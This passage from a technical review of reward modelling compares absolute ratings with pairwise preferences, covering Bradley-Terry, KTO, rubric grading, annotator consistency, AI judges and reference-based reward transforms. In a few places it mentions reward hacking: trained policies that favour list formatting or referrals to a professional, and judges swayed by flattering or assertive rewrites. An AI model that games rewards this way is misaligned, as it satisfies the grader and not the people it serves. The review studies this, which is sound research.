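| 10 subtracted from every score | 0.58 | 3.75 |
| Each prompt centered on zero | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 7 subtracted for A, 7 added for B | 0.58 | 3.55 |

Four labels are enough to favor the true scores. But they provide little information about the order of the responses to each prompt, because the loss depends on each response separately and both responses to A have the same label.

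A score of zero now means that the two labels are equally likely, which is a meaningful threshold as long as the developer doesn't reweight the data. If she counts every good label three times to make up for a shortage of them, a response that half the annotators would reject scores log 3, or about 1.1, which is well above the threshold.

### KTO and its moving reference point

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses labels of this kind to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method also has a reference point, which is easy to mistake for a threshold of acceptability.

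KTO measures how far training has changed the probability of a response. With π as the current policy and π₀ as a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from, the implied reward is

h(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The value of an example is then

λ_D σ(β(h − z₀)) if its label is "desirable", and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − h)) if it is "undesirable".

Training maximizes the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U set the importance of the two labels, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and z₀ is the reference point, defined as

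z₀ = KL(π‖π₀).

z₀ is the average of h over responses that the current policy would write. When training starts from π₀, the two models are identical, so z₀ is zero. z₀ rises as the policy moves away from π₀.

With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, a desirable response with h = 5 has a value of 0.62 when z₀ is 0, 0.50 when z₀ is 5 and 0.38 when z₀ is 10. The response, its label and its probability are the same in all three cases. Only the policy's behavior on other responses differs, so the reference point z₀ is not a fixed threshold.

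In practice it moves even more irregularly. Sampling new responses from the policy is slow, so the researchers take a small batch of training examples, pair each prompt with a response to another prompt, and average h over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they replace it with zero. They use the result for every example in the batch, then compute a new one for the next batch.

The reference point helps training. If the policy indiscriminately makes responses more likely, z₀ rises along with h, so the value of desirable examples doesn't improve. Removing z₀ lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

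Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting z₀ to zero in some cases, such as when the starting model has already learned to imitate the same desirable responses. This fixes the reference point, but h = 0 still only means that the policy gives a response the same probability as π₀ did. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from one in a billion to two in a billion, its implied reward is 0.69, while a good answer that falls from 40% to 30% gets −0.29. The researchers also show that, for a policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty, β times the implied reward equals the true reward minus a term that depends on the prompt. This term is another shift c(x), so h can't provide a common floor for all prompts.

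KTO can apply a fixed standard only through its labels, and in most of the experiments those labels came from comparisons. The researchers labeled each preferred response desirable and each rejected one undesirable, which they call "a naive assumption". Summary c, with the wrong woman and the impossible swim, would be labeled desirable because d was worse. Summary b would be labeled undesirable because a was better, though the annotator would have published both. For data with ratings, the researchers suggest labeling responses above "some threshold" desirable, which leaves the developer to choose the threshold.

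A policy trained with KTO scored 13.5 percentage points higher on GSM8K than one trained on the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that uses pairs. But GSM8K measures how well a policy solves math problems, not how often it gives an answer that annotators would reject.

### Grading against a rubric

Since 2025, much work on single-response grading has used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for what a response to a particular prompt should contain. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these per-criterion results can always be converted into a pairwise preference, but a preference can't show which criteria a response met.

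*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for medical and scientific questions, with reference answers as a guide. Each item is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In one version of the method, the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight.

Suppose a rubric has two essential items, two important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, for a total weight of 4.9. A response that misses one essential item but satisfies everything else scores 3.9/4.9, or 0.80. A response that meets both essential items and avoids the pitfall, but misses the rest, scores 0.59. The formula has no passing mark, although the word "essential" suggests one.

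The rubrics improved training. The researchers compared policies on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on plain grades from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. When the grader used the same scale but also had a rubric, the trained policy scored 35.9%. Rubrics written by humans did about as well, at 34.8%, and rubrics written without reference answers reached 32.0%. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, which probably favors policies trained that way.

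Rubrics can leave the meaning of a grade open too. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, the grader scores each criterion from 0 to 2 for how "appropriate" the response is, but the levels are not defined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) defines its levels as 0 for incorrect or missing, 0.5 for partly correct, incomplete or slightly wrong, and 1 for fully correct. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed violation of a pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for the other criteria, so whoever writes the pitfall also sets a condition for passing.

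*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of points with a statistical model from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong responses from weak ones. The model estimates a response's hidden quality from which criteria it passes and fails, so two responses with the same points can get different rewards. Across four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks, the method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard training method that scores each response against others for the same prompt. But the estimated quality is specific to each rubric, so a score of zero on one prompt may not mean the same as zero on another.

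A grader can also give a single response an absolute-looking grade without training on absolute labels. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model, a language model that writes an evaluation and ends it with a grade. For each pair in the training data, the model grades the two responses separately, several times each. A grade for the preferred response earns a reward if it is above the rejected response's average, and a grade for the rejected response earns a reward if it is below the preferred response's average. In the paper's example, the averages are 7.1 and 5.2. Lowering every grade by three points would change the averages to 4.1 and 2.2 but leave the rewards the same. A grade of 7 for an essay therefore depends partly on how the language model tended to grade before this training.

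## How consistent ratings and comparisons are

The usual argument for collecting pairwise preferences is that people compare responses more consistently than they grade them. Several experiments have collected both kinds of judgment about the same items, and most support this, but they nearly always measure consistency as agreement about order. Two annotators can agree about the order of three responses if one rates them 4, 3 and 2 and the other rates them 3, 2 and 1. But if the threshold for acceptability is between 2 and 3, they disagree about whether the middle response is acceptable. So evidence that comparisons order responses better doesn't show which format is better for judging how good the responses are.

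### Ordering words and paintings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked online workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The study also used best-worst scaling, in which a worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. Those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons among the four terms. A term's best-worst score is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

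The researchers collected the same number of answers in both formats, about 64,000. To measure reliability, they split the answers at random into two halves, ranked the terms using each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% as many answers. The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

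A worker has to consider four terms for each best-worst answer and only one for each rating, so equal numbers of answers don't mean equal effort. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the difference. They had workers rate 180 terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days after the first. Workers changed their rating in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. They did not run a similar test for best-worst choices.

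The researchers labeled zero on the rating scale "not at all positive or negative". Best-worst scores have no such neutral point. Each answer adds one vote for "most positive" and one for "most negative", and every term appeared in eight sets of four, so the scores would average zero across the list even if every term were positive.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats more closely. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, to judge 150 paintings on five aspects, including composition and brush technique. Each expert rated the 50 paintings in one category from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, the same expert compared 612 pairs of those paintings, with ties allowed.

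The experts agreed more on how to rank the items when they compared them than when they rated them. The researchers measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts produce the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings agree little. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect.

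But the comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings about 7, so each ranking from comparisons involved far more work. To compare the formats more evenly, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons and 28.7% of the converted verdicts. Agreement corrected for chance was also higher for the direct comparisons, at 0.373 against 0.306. So the extra judgments don't explain the whole advantage. Some of it may still come from familiarity, since every expert had already studied the paintings before comparing them.

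*Is It All Relative?*, a review of psychological research on job performance ratings, attitudes and personality traits, similarly argues that raters are often more accurate when they compare a person with others than when they rate that person on a scale without reference to anyone else. Its evidence concerns validity (how well a rating measures what it is supposed to measure), which is a stronger test than agreement among raters.

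### When a rating and a preference disagree

If ratings and pairwise preferences measured the same opinion, the response with the higher rating should usually win the comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise preferences with "equal" as an option, and converted the ratings into a verdict on each pair. The table gives the results for 500 comparisons by human annotators.

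| Verdict from the ratings | Direct comparison: equal | Direct comparison: response 1 | Direct comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and pairwise comparisons give the same verdict in only 40.6% of cases. Most of the mismatches are mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all cases). The two formats produce opposite winners in 14.2% of cases. With the language model GPT-3.5 as the annotator, the verdicts matched in 42% of about 42,000 comparisons and had opposite winners in 8.9%.

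A match rate of 40.6% is still low, because two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals as those in the table would match 33% of the time.

Ordinary disagreement among annotators could explain much of this. The researchers also compared one annotator's preferences on 500 pairs with the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, close to the 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table, which uses the same scoring rule.

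The format can also change what annotators pay attention to. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. When annotators rated the responses one at a time, the dense one lost marks for being dense and not following the instructions, while the dull one got an average score. A threshold just below average would have rejected the response that won the comparison.

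Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its preferences, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. Human judges evaluated how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers directly, the preference-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. An evaluation based on comparisons can therefore favor a reward model trained on comparisons.

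### The matched test on HelpSteer2

RewardBench checks whether a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to compare training on ratings with training on preferences for the same responses.

The formats agreed much better here than in the Alpaca study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the overall preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. It probably helped that annotators made both judgments in one sitting and that the researchers averaged several people's judgments. The comparisons still added detail, since annotators had consistent preferences in 45.5% of equally rated pairs.

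All the reward models started from the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The strength-weighted loss in the table multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

| Training data and order | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences only, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences only, strength-weighted loss | 92.7 |
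| Ratings, then preferences with the strength-weighted loss | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into preferences | 92.9 |
| Preferences with the strength-weighted loss, then ratings | 92.2 |

The RewardBench scores of 93.0 for ratings and 92.7 for preferences are too close to favor either format. The benchmark has 2,985 items, and Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that scored highest on it.

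The score of 93.7 is better evidence that the two formats complement each other. A second round of training on converted ratings left the score at 92.9, which suggests the gain came from new information in the preferences and not just from more training. The gain is modest, though, and the combined model scored 93.3 after the researchers removed 42 prompts that shared wording with RewardBench prompts.

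RewardBench checks only the order of two scores, so it can't show whether the second stage preserved the zero point of the ratings. The extrapolated version of this model clearly didn't keep the 0-to-4 scale, since some scores were as low as −33.5. Wang and colleagues recommend rating-trained models for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and write that Bradley-Terry models can only filter responses relative to one another. By that advice, a developer shouldn't use an absolute threshold with Wang and colleagues' most accurate model.

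Their agreement figures also need care because they were calculated after filtering. They used Cohen's κ, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.878 for the preferences and 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. For the raw preferences, κ was 0.489.

The researchers first kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were more than two steps apart, which raised κ from 0.489 to 0.843. They then dropped the pairs whose preferences averaged about zero, which raised it to 0.878. Discarding disagreement raises agreement in any format, and this last step has no equivalent for ratings. The paper gives no raw figure for the ratings, so its results don't establish which format annotators used more consistently. The preference figures also exclude every answer of "Neither response is valid".

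### How differently people use a scale

Ratings can express how good a response is, but a 3 from one annotator may not mean the same as a 3 from another. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each expert's average rating fell between 2.30 and 3.65, with the lowest and highest averages at those two values. One expert used the extreme ratings of 1 and 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Some of this spread may reflect the paintings, since each group of five experts judged a different category. But the ratings varied this much even though the experts had a written description of every level and could look at reference paintings for each one while they worked.

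These differences have a limited effect on how the paintings are ranked. A strict expert and a lenient one can rank them identically, and the rankings derived from each expert's ratings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 with the group's ranking. The differences matter much more when a threshold decides which paintings are acceptable. If 3 means acceptable, an expert who averages 2.30 probably rejects most of the paintings, while one who averages 3.65 accepts most of them. Combining their judgments therefore involves deciding whose standard should count.

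Personal habits still affect comparisons. Some experts never declared a tie, while one did so for 25.7% of pairs. But an expert who is strict or lenient about both paintings can't express that in a pairwise comparison. This removes a source of disagreement, but also loses information about how good the paintings are in absolute terms.

A single annotator's standard can also drift. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful prompts were. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points, as did 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

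The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent the ratings are, because the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of its seven pairs of similar prompts. In the three pairs with the same meaning, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words, so one of those ratings would be on the wrong side of any threshold a developer chose.

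One PRISM annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help. A greeting gives annotators little to form an opinion about, and Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers "non-attitudes", a survey research term for responses with no real opinion behind them. They classified 25 of the 44 large rating differences on identical PRISM items as non-attitudes. An annotator with no opinion about one greeting would presumably have no steady preference between two greetings either. The researchers could not test this in either dataset because they analyzed only ratings.

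Averaging over annotators cancels the errors from inconsistency only if they go in both directions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

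### Fixing the scale with a few agreed ratings

Even when ratings are unreliable overall, some may be reliable enough to serve as anchors. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and a small number of ratings to place that order on the 1-to-5 scale. For each combination of category and aspect, they looked for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, and chose those on which the experts' ratings differed least. This gave them three to six anchors per combination.

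They then ran an Elo procedure like the one used in chess. Every painting starts at 1,500 points, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner, with more points moving when the result is surprising. After each pass through the comparisons, the procedure moves every anchor 15% of the way toward a target set by its rating. Targets for neighboring levels are 400 points apart. If an anchor's target is 1,900 and a pass leaves it at 1,800, the correction moves it to 1,815. The corrected scores then affect how many points other paintings gain or lose in later comparisons.

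After 150 passes, the researchers converted each painting's points q into a score:

score = 1 + 4σ(aq + b).

They chose a and b to fit the anchors' ratings. Comparisons alone couldn't have determined b.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the 1-to-5 scale with the same anchors, and by 0.28 without anchors. So with anchors, the choice of ranking method has little effect on the scores. The check can't show that the levels are correct, since both methods used the same anchors. If the five experts all rated an anchor too high, both methods would score the other paintings too high as well.

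Collecting the information about level took only 7 of the 115 hours of expert time. The experts compared paintings across a whole category, so a few anchors could fix the scale for all 50. Collecting it would take more time for ordinary reward data, where comparisons are between responses to the same prompt and each prompt needs its own anchor.

### AI judges, singly and in pairs

Developers often use a language model instead of a human annotator to judge responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in both formats and checked the results against reference scores. When GPT-5 scored responses singly from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in 3.9% of pairs. With a tie counted as half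 right, its accuracy was 60.5% from single scores and 80.6% from comparisons.

GPT-5 could often detect a difference between responses that had tied when scored singly. In 3,662 pairs, the single scores were equal but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the responses in those pairs, it was right 78.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with an open-weight model that judged paintings. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.50 with the experts' combined scores when it rated paintings singly, and 0.64 when it compared them. The combined scores may have favored comparison, because comparisons had determined most of their order.

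Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found an advantage for single scores. They rewrote the response that an AI judge had ranked lower in each pair, making it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the rewriting reversed about 35% of paired verdicts but only about 9% of verdicts from single scores. In another test, the judges were supposed to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses followed all of them. The judges gave the two responses equal single scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called them tied in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

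These findings are compatible with Landesberg's. Judges tend to miss small differences when they score responses one at a time, but when they compare responses they notice both real improvements and irrelevant changes of style. Comparisons are therefore more useful when one response is better, and riskier when the responses are equally good or when a model can learn to win on style.

Those results all come from pairs of responses. Landesberg's main test, which used four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, also contains information about the absolute level of quality. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's single scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Together, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the average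 scores for each prompt. GPT-5 was better at recognizing prompts where all the responses were weak than at picking the best response to a given prompt. Landesberg correctly warns that agreement about differences between prompts makes a judge look more useful for best-of-N than it is. But a developer who wants to set a floor on quality needs exactly those differences, and comparisons within a prompt can't supply them.

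A judge can put prompts in roughly the right order and still be too lenient about all of them. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open-weight models on search results that human assessors had graded for relevance. When the models labeled each passage simply as relevant or not, they rated 19% to 45% of passages too high and 2% to 11% too low. Part of this excess may come from the wording, because the assessors' standard counts a merely "related" passage as not relevant. The models were also about as confident in their wrong labels as in their right ones, so requiring higher confidence wouldn't remove many of the errors.

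When these models compared two passages, between 24% and 45% of their verdicts changed after Yu and colleagues swapped the order. Even when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of the verdicts changed. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were right 85% to 93% of the time.

If an AI judge is uniformly too lenient, a developer can compare a sample of its scores with human labels and raise the threshold. The result depends on who provided the labels. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 for a panel of three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 for a panel of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the gap. Using a judge 64 times larger didn't close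 it.

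## Using a reference response as the threshold

A developer who has comparisons but no ratings can set a threshold by choosing one response as a reference and subtracting its score from the scores of the others. A positive difference means that the reward model predicts annotators will prefer the response to the reference. This method needs no new labels, but a poorly chosen reference makes the threshold unreliable.

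### Setting the average to zero

After training their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, using answers that contractors had written to show the desired behavior. They could choose the zero point because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

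Subtracting the average score of the human-written answers changes every score by the same amount, so it can't correct shifts that differ between prompts. The reward model in the earlier example subtracted 7 for prompt A and added 7 for prompt B, so it scored the acceptable responses to A at −4 and −5 and the unacceptable responses to B at 3 and 2. Suppose each prompt also has a human-written answer with a true quality of 1. The model scores these answers at −6 and 8, which average 1. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves the responses to A at −5 and −6 and the responses to B at 2 and 1. The human-written answers now average zero, but the model still rejects the acceptable responses to A and accepts the unacceptable responses to B.

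Subtracting each prompt's own reference score solves this because it removes that prompt's shift c(x). The responses to A then score 2 and 1, and the responses to B score −5 and −6.

### A reward for beating the reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago built a training method on this idea in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt, and they worked out which reward would train a policy to write good responses.

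Their target is the policy that results from taking the starting model π₀ and keeping only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y|x) × P(good | x, y).

Policy training with a reward u and a KL penalty of weight β has a known best solution, whose probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(u(x, y)/β).

With β = 1, the two expressions match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. (Other values of β make the selection stricter or looser.) Under Bradley-Terry, that probability depends on the gap between the response's score and the reference's, so

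u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The table shows how this reward changes with the gap.

| Score minus reference score | Chance of beating the reference | Transformed reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | 0.97 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 0.01 |

An extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward when a response is well below the reference, and almost nothing when it is well above. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, although a user might barely notice the difference. Training on the transformed reward multiplies those odds by only 1.01. For two responses that beat the reference 0.1% and 1% of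 the time, training on either reward multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10.

The formula bends the reward curve at the reference but doesn't stop the policy from producing worse responses. A response that matches the reference gets −0.69, and a slightly worse one gets slightly less.

### Good on every count

Developers often want responses to be both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each. If they add the raw scores, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for any amount of harm. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness reference and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time each, while another beats one of them 99% of the time and the other only 45%. The raw scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.4 in both cases, so training on the sum doesn't favor the balanced response.

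Adding the transformed rewards is the same as multiplying the probabilities. The balanced response gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the lopsided one gets 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.45, so training favors the balanced one by a factor of 1.8. A transformed reward can't rise above zero, which also limits how much one quality can make up for another. A response with a 10% chance of beating the harmlessness reference can't get a combined score above 0.10, however helpful it is.

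Below that limit, a high chance on one count can still offset a low chance on the other. A response with chances of 99.9% and 30% gets 0.30, which is more than the 0.25 for a response with 50% on both. The product equals the true chance of being good on both counts only if the two judgments are independent for any given response. If a response is good on each count 70% of the time, the product is 0.49, but the true chance could be anything from 0.40 to 0.70. It would be closer to 0.70 if annotators let one impression influence every rating.

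### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversations in which annotators had compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores.

Two AI judges compared the trained policies with the starting model. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than policies trained on raw scores. The transformed-reward policies also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores, and relied less on tricks that reward models tend to favor, such as formatting everything as a list or telling the user to see a professional. When the researchers combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum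 of transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, even in best-of-N, which involves no policy training.

They also tried each half of the method alone. Applying the log-sigmoid formula with a fixed reference score of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. This is expected given the free constant c(x), because a score of zero is easy to reach on some prompts and impossible on others. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change which policy is best.

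Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless got better results from subtraction alone in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. They subtracted the average score of up to five responses from the starting model. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the resulting policy won 32.4% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. The best policy is the same with or without the subtraction, so the gain presumably came from steadier training or from the way they rescaled the rewards. They also report that the method helped most on prompts where the starting model did badly, but they identified those prompts by their low average raw scores, which could also reflect a low c(x).

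The log-sigmoid did less well in a later comparison. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with PPO on several versions of the reward and had an AI judge compare the results with the starting model, adjusting for length. The model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the time, the log-sigmoid version won 47.6%, and their own version, σ(r − r_ref), won 70.8%. On a second benchmark, the log-sigmoid version beat the starting model but still did worse than the σ(r − r_ref) version.

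The log-sigmoid reward keeps falling as a response gets worse, while σ(r − r_ref) levels off at zero. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded because extreme values destabilize PPO. However, moving from four points below the reference to three points below adds only 0.03 to their reward, compared with 0.97 for the log-sigmoid. The bounded reward therefore does much less to encourage improvement in a policy's worst responses. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of this difference, because they also used different references.

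All these tests measured whether responses beat those of a starting model or of another policy, so they don't show how many were acceptable.

### References defined by rank

The 85th percentile is a convenient reference because a developer can compute it for any prompt. Several methods go further and use only a response's rank among responses from a starting model. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's score with the share of the starting model's responses that score lower, counting ties as half. The starting model's responses then have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whichever reward model produced the original scores.

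*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity to train a policy on single responses. Such training normally requires a constant for each prompt that takes too much compute to estimate. This is one reason methods such as DPO use pairs, where the constant cancels. When the scores are ranks, the constant is the same for every prompt and has a simple formula.

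Matrenok and colleagues present this as learning from absolute rewards, and the reward model can be one trained on ratings. But converting its scores to ranks discards the absolute level again. They also trained a policy to write programs, scoring each program by the share of tests it passed. A response's rank is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. A program that passes 30% of its tests is wrong, yet it ranks near the top if the starting model's programs usually pass fewer. If all the starting model's programs fail every test, another program that fails every test gets the highest possible rank, 1.

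Rank can also determine when to stop sampling. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, wanted to avoid drawing a fixed number of responses when an early one is good enough. A fixed score threshold wouldn't work, because median scores varied widely across 100 prompts. Instead they used the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores as a benchmark κ, and gave a response with score v the acceptance rate

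min[2σ(v − κ), 1].

The acceptance rate is 100% for a response at or above the benchmark, 54% for a response one point below it, and 24% for a response two points below it. The program estimates the benchmark from the responses drawn so far and stops when the best of them reaches a target acceptance rate. It achieved the same acceptance rates as best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer responses.

That saving is useful, but "acceptance rate" is too strong a name. Kalayci and colleagues describe it as approximating the chance that a user accepts the response, though they collected no judgments from users. If a language model can't answer a prompt, the best 1% of its wrong answers still have an acceptance rate of 100%.

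### When the reference is itself unacceptable

If the reference is the false summary d of the beach post, summary c passes because annotators prefer it to d, even though c is also false.

Suppose the reward model has learned every gap perfectly, and a true quality of zero means just acceptable. The language model is good at prompt A, so the reference there has a true quality of 4, but it is bad at prompt B, where the reference has a true quality of −6.

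| Response | True quality | Quality of the reference | Chance of beating the reference | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 3 | 4 | 27% | −1.31 |
| A, worse | 2 | 4 | 12% | −2.13 |
| B, better | −4 | −6 | 88% | −0.13 |
| B, worse | −5 | −6 | 73% | −0.31 |

Both acceptable responses fail and both unacceptable ones pass. On prompt B, a response only has to be better than a bad reference response to pass. More comparisons wouldn't help, since the reward model has made no errors.

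A bad reference also weakens training where it is needed most. Improving a response to B from −4 to 1 would make it acceptable, but it adds only 0.13 to the transformed reward because both versions are well above the reference. With β = 1, training on the transformed reward multiplies the odds of the acceptable response over the other by 1.13, compared with 148 for training on raw scores.

For each prompt, about 15% of the starting model's responses beat a reference set at their 85th percentile, whether the model has mastered the subject or knows nothing about it. A percentile reference therefore removes all differences in quality between prompts, which made up most of the variation in Landesberg's data.

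### Who certifies the reference

Human-written references can be poor. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of their reference summaries to zero. Reddit users had written these summaries for their own posts, and the researchers had filtered them by length and topic. The summary for the beach post begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and leaves out that it is his first date ever. On a set of news articles, annotators preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. Responses that win comparisons can also be poor references. In one safety dataset, Shen and colleagues found responses that annotators had preferred but also labeled unsafe.

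A good reference has to be barely acceptable for its own prompt. If it is much better, as a contractor's model answer is meant to be, the threshold rejects acceptable responses. Someone therefore has to judge the reference by itself, which is an absolute judgment. The method saves work mainly because it needs only one such judgment per prompt instead of one per response.

That judgment depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their ability to spot harmful text. They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, even if the request was potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An answer to a dangerous question could therefore be a proper reference under the training instructions and unacceptable under the evaluation instructions.

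The reward model must also score the reference correctly, because an error in that score moves the threshold for every response to that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on summaries that annotators had improved by shortening them. The model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Such a model would tend to score a short but adequate reference too low, which could let longer, worse summaries pass.

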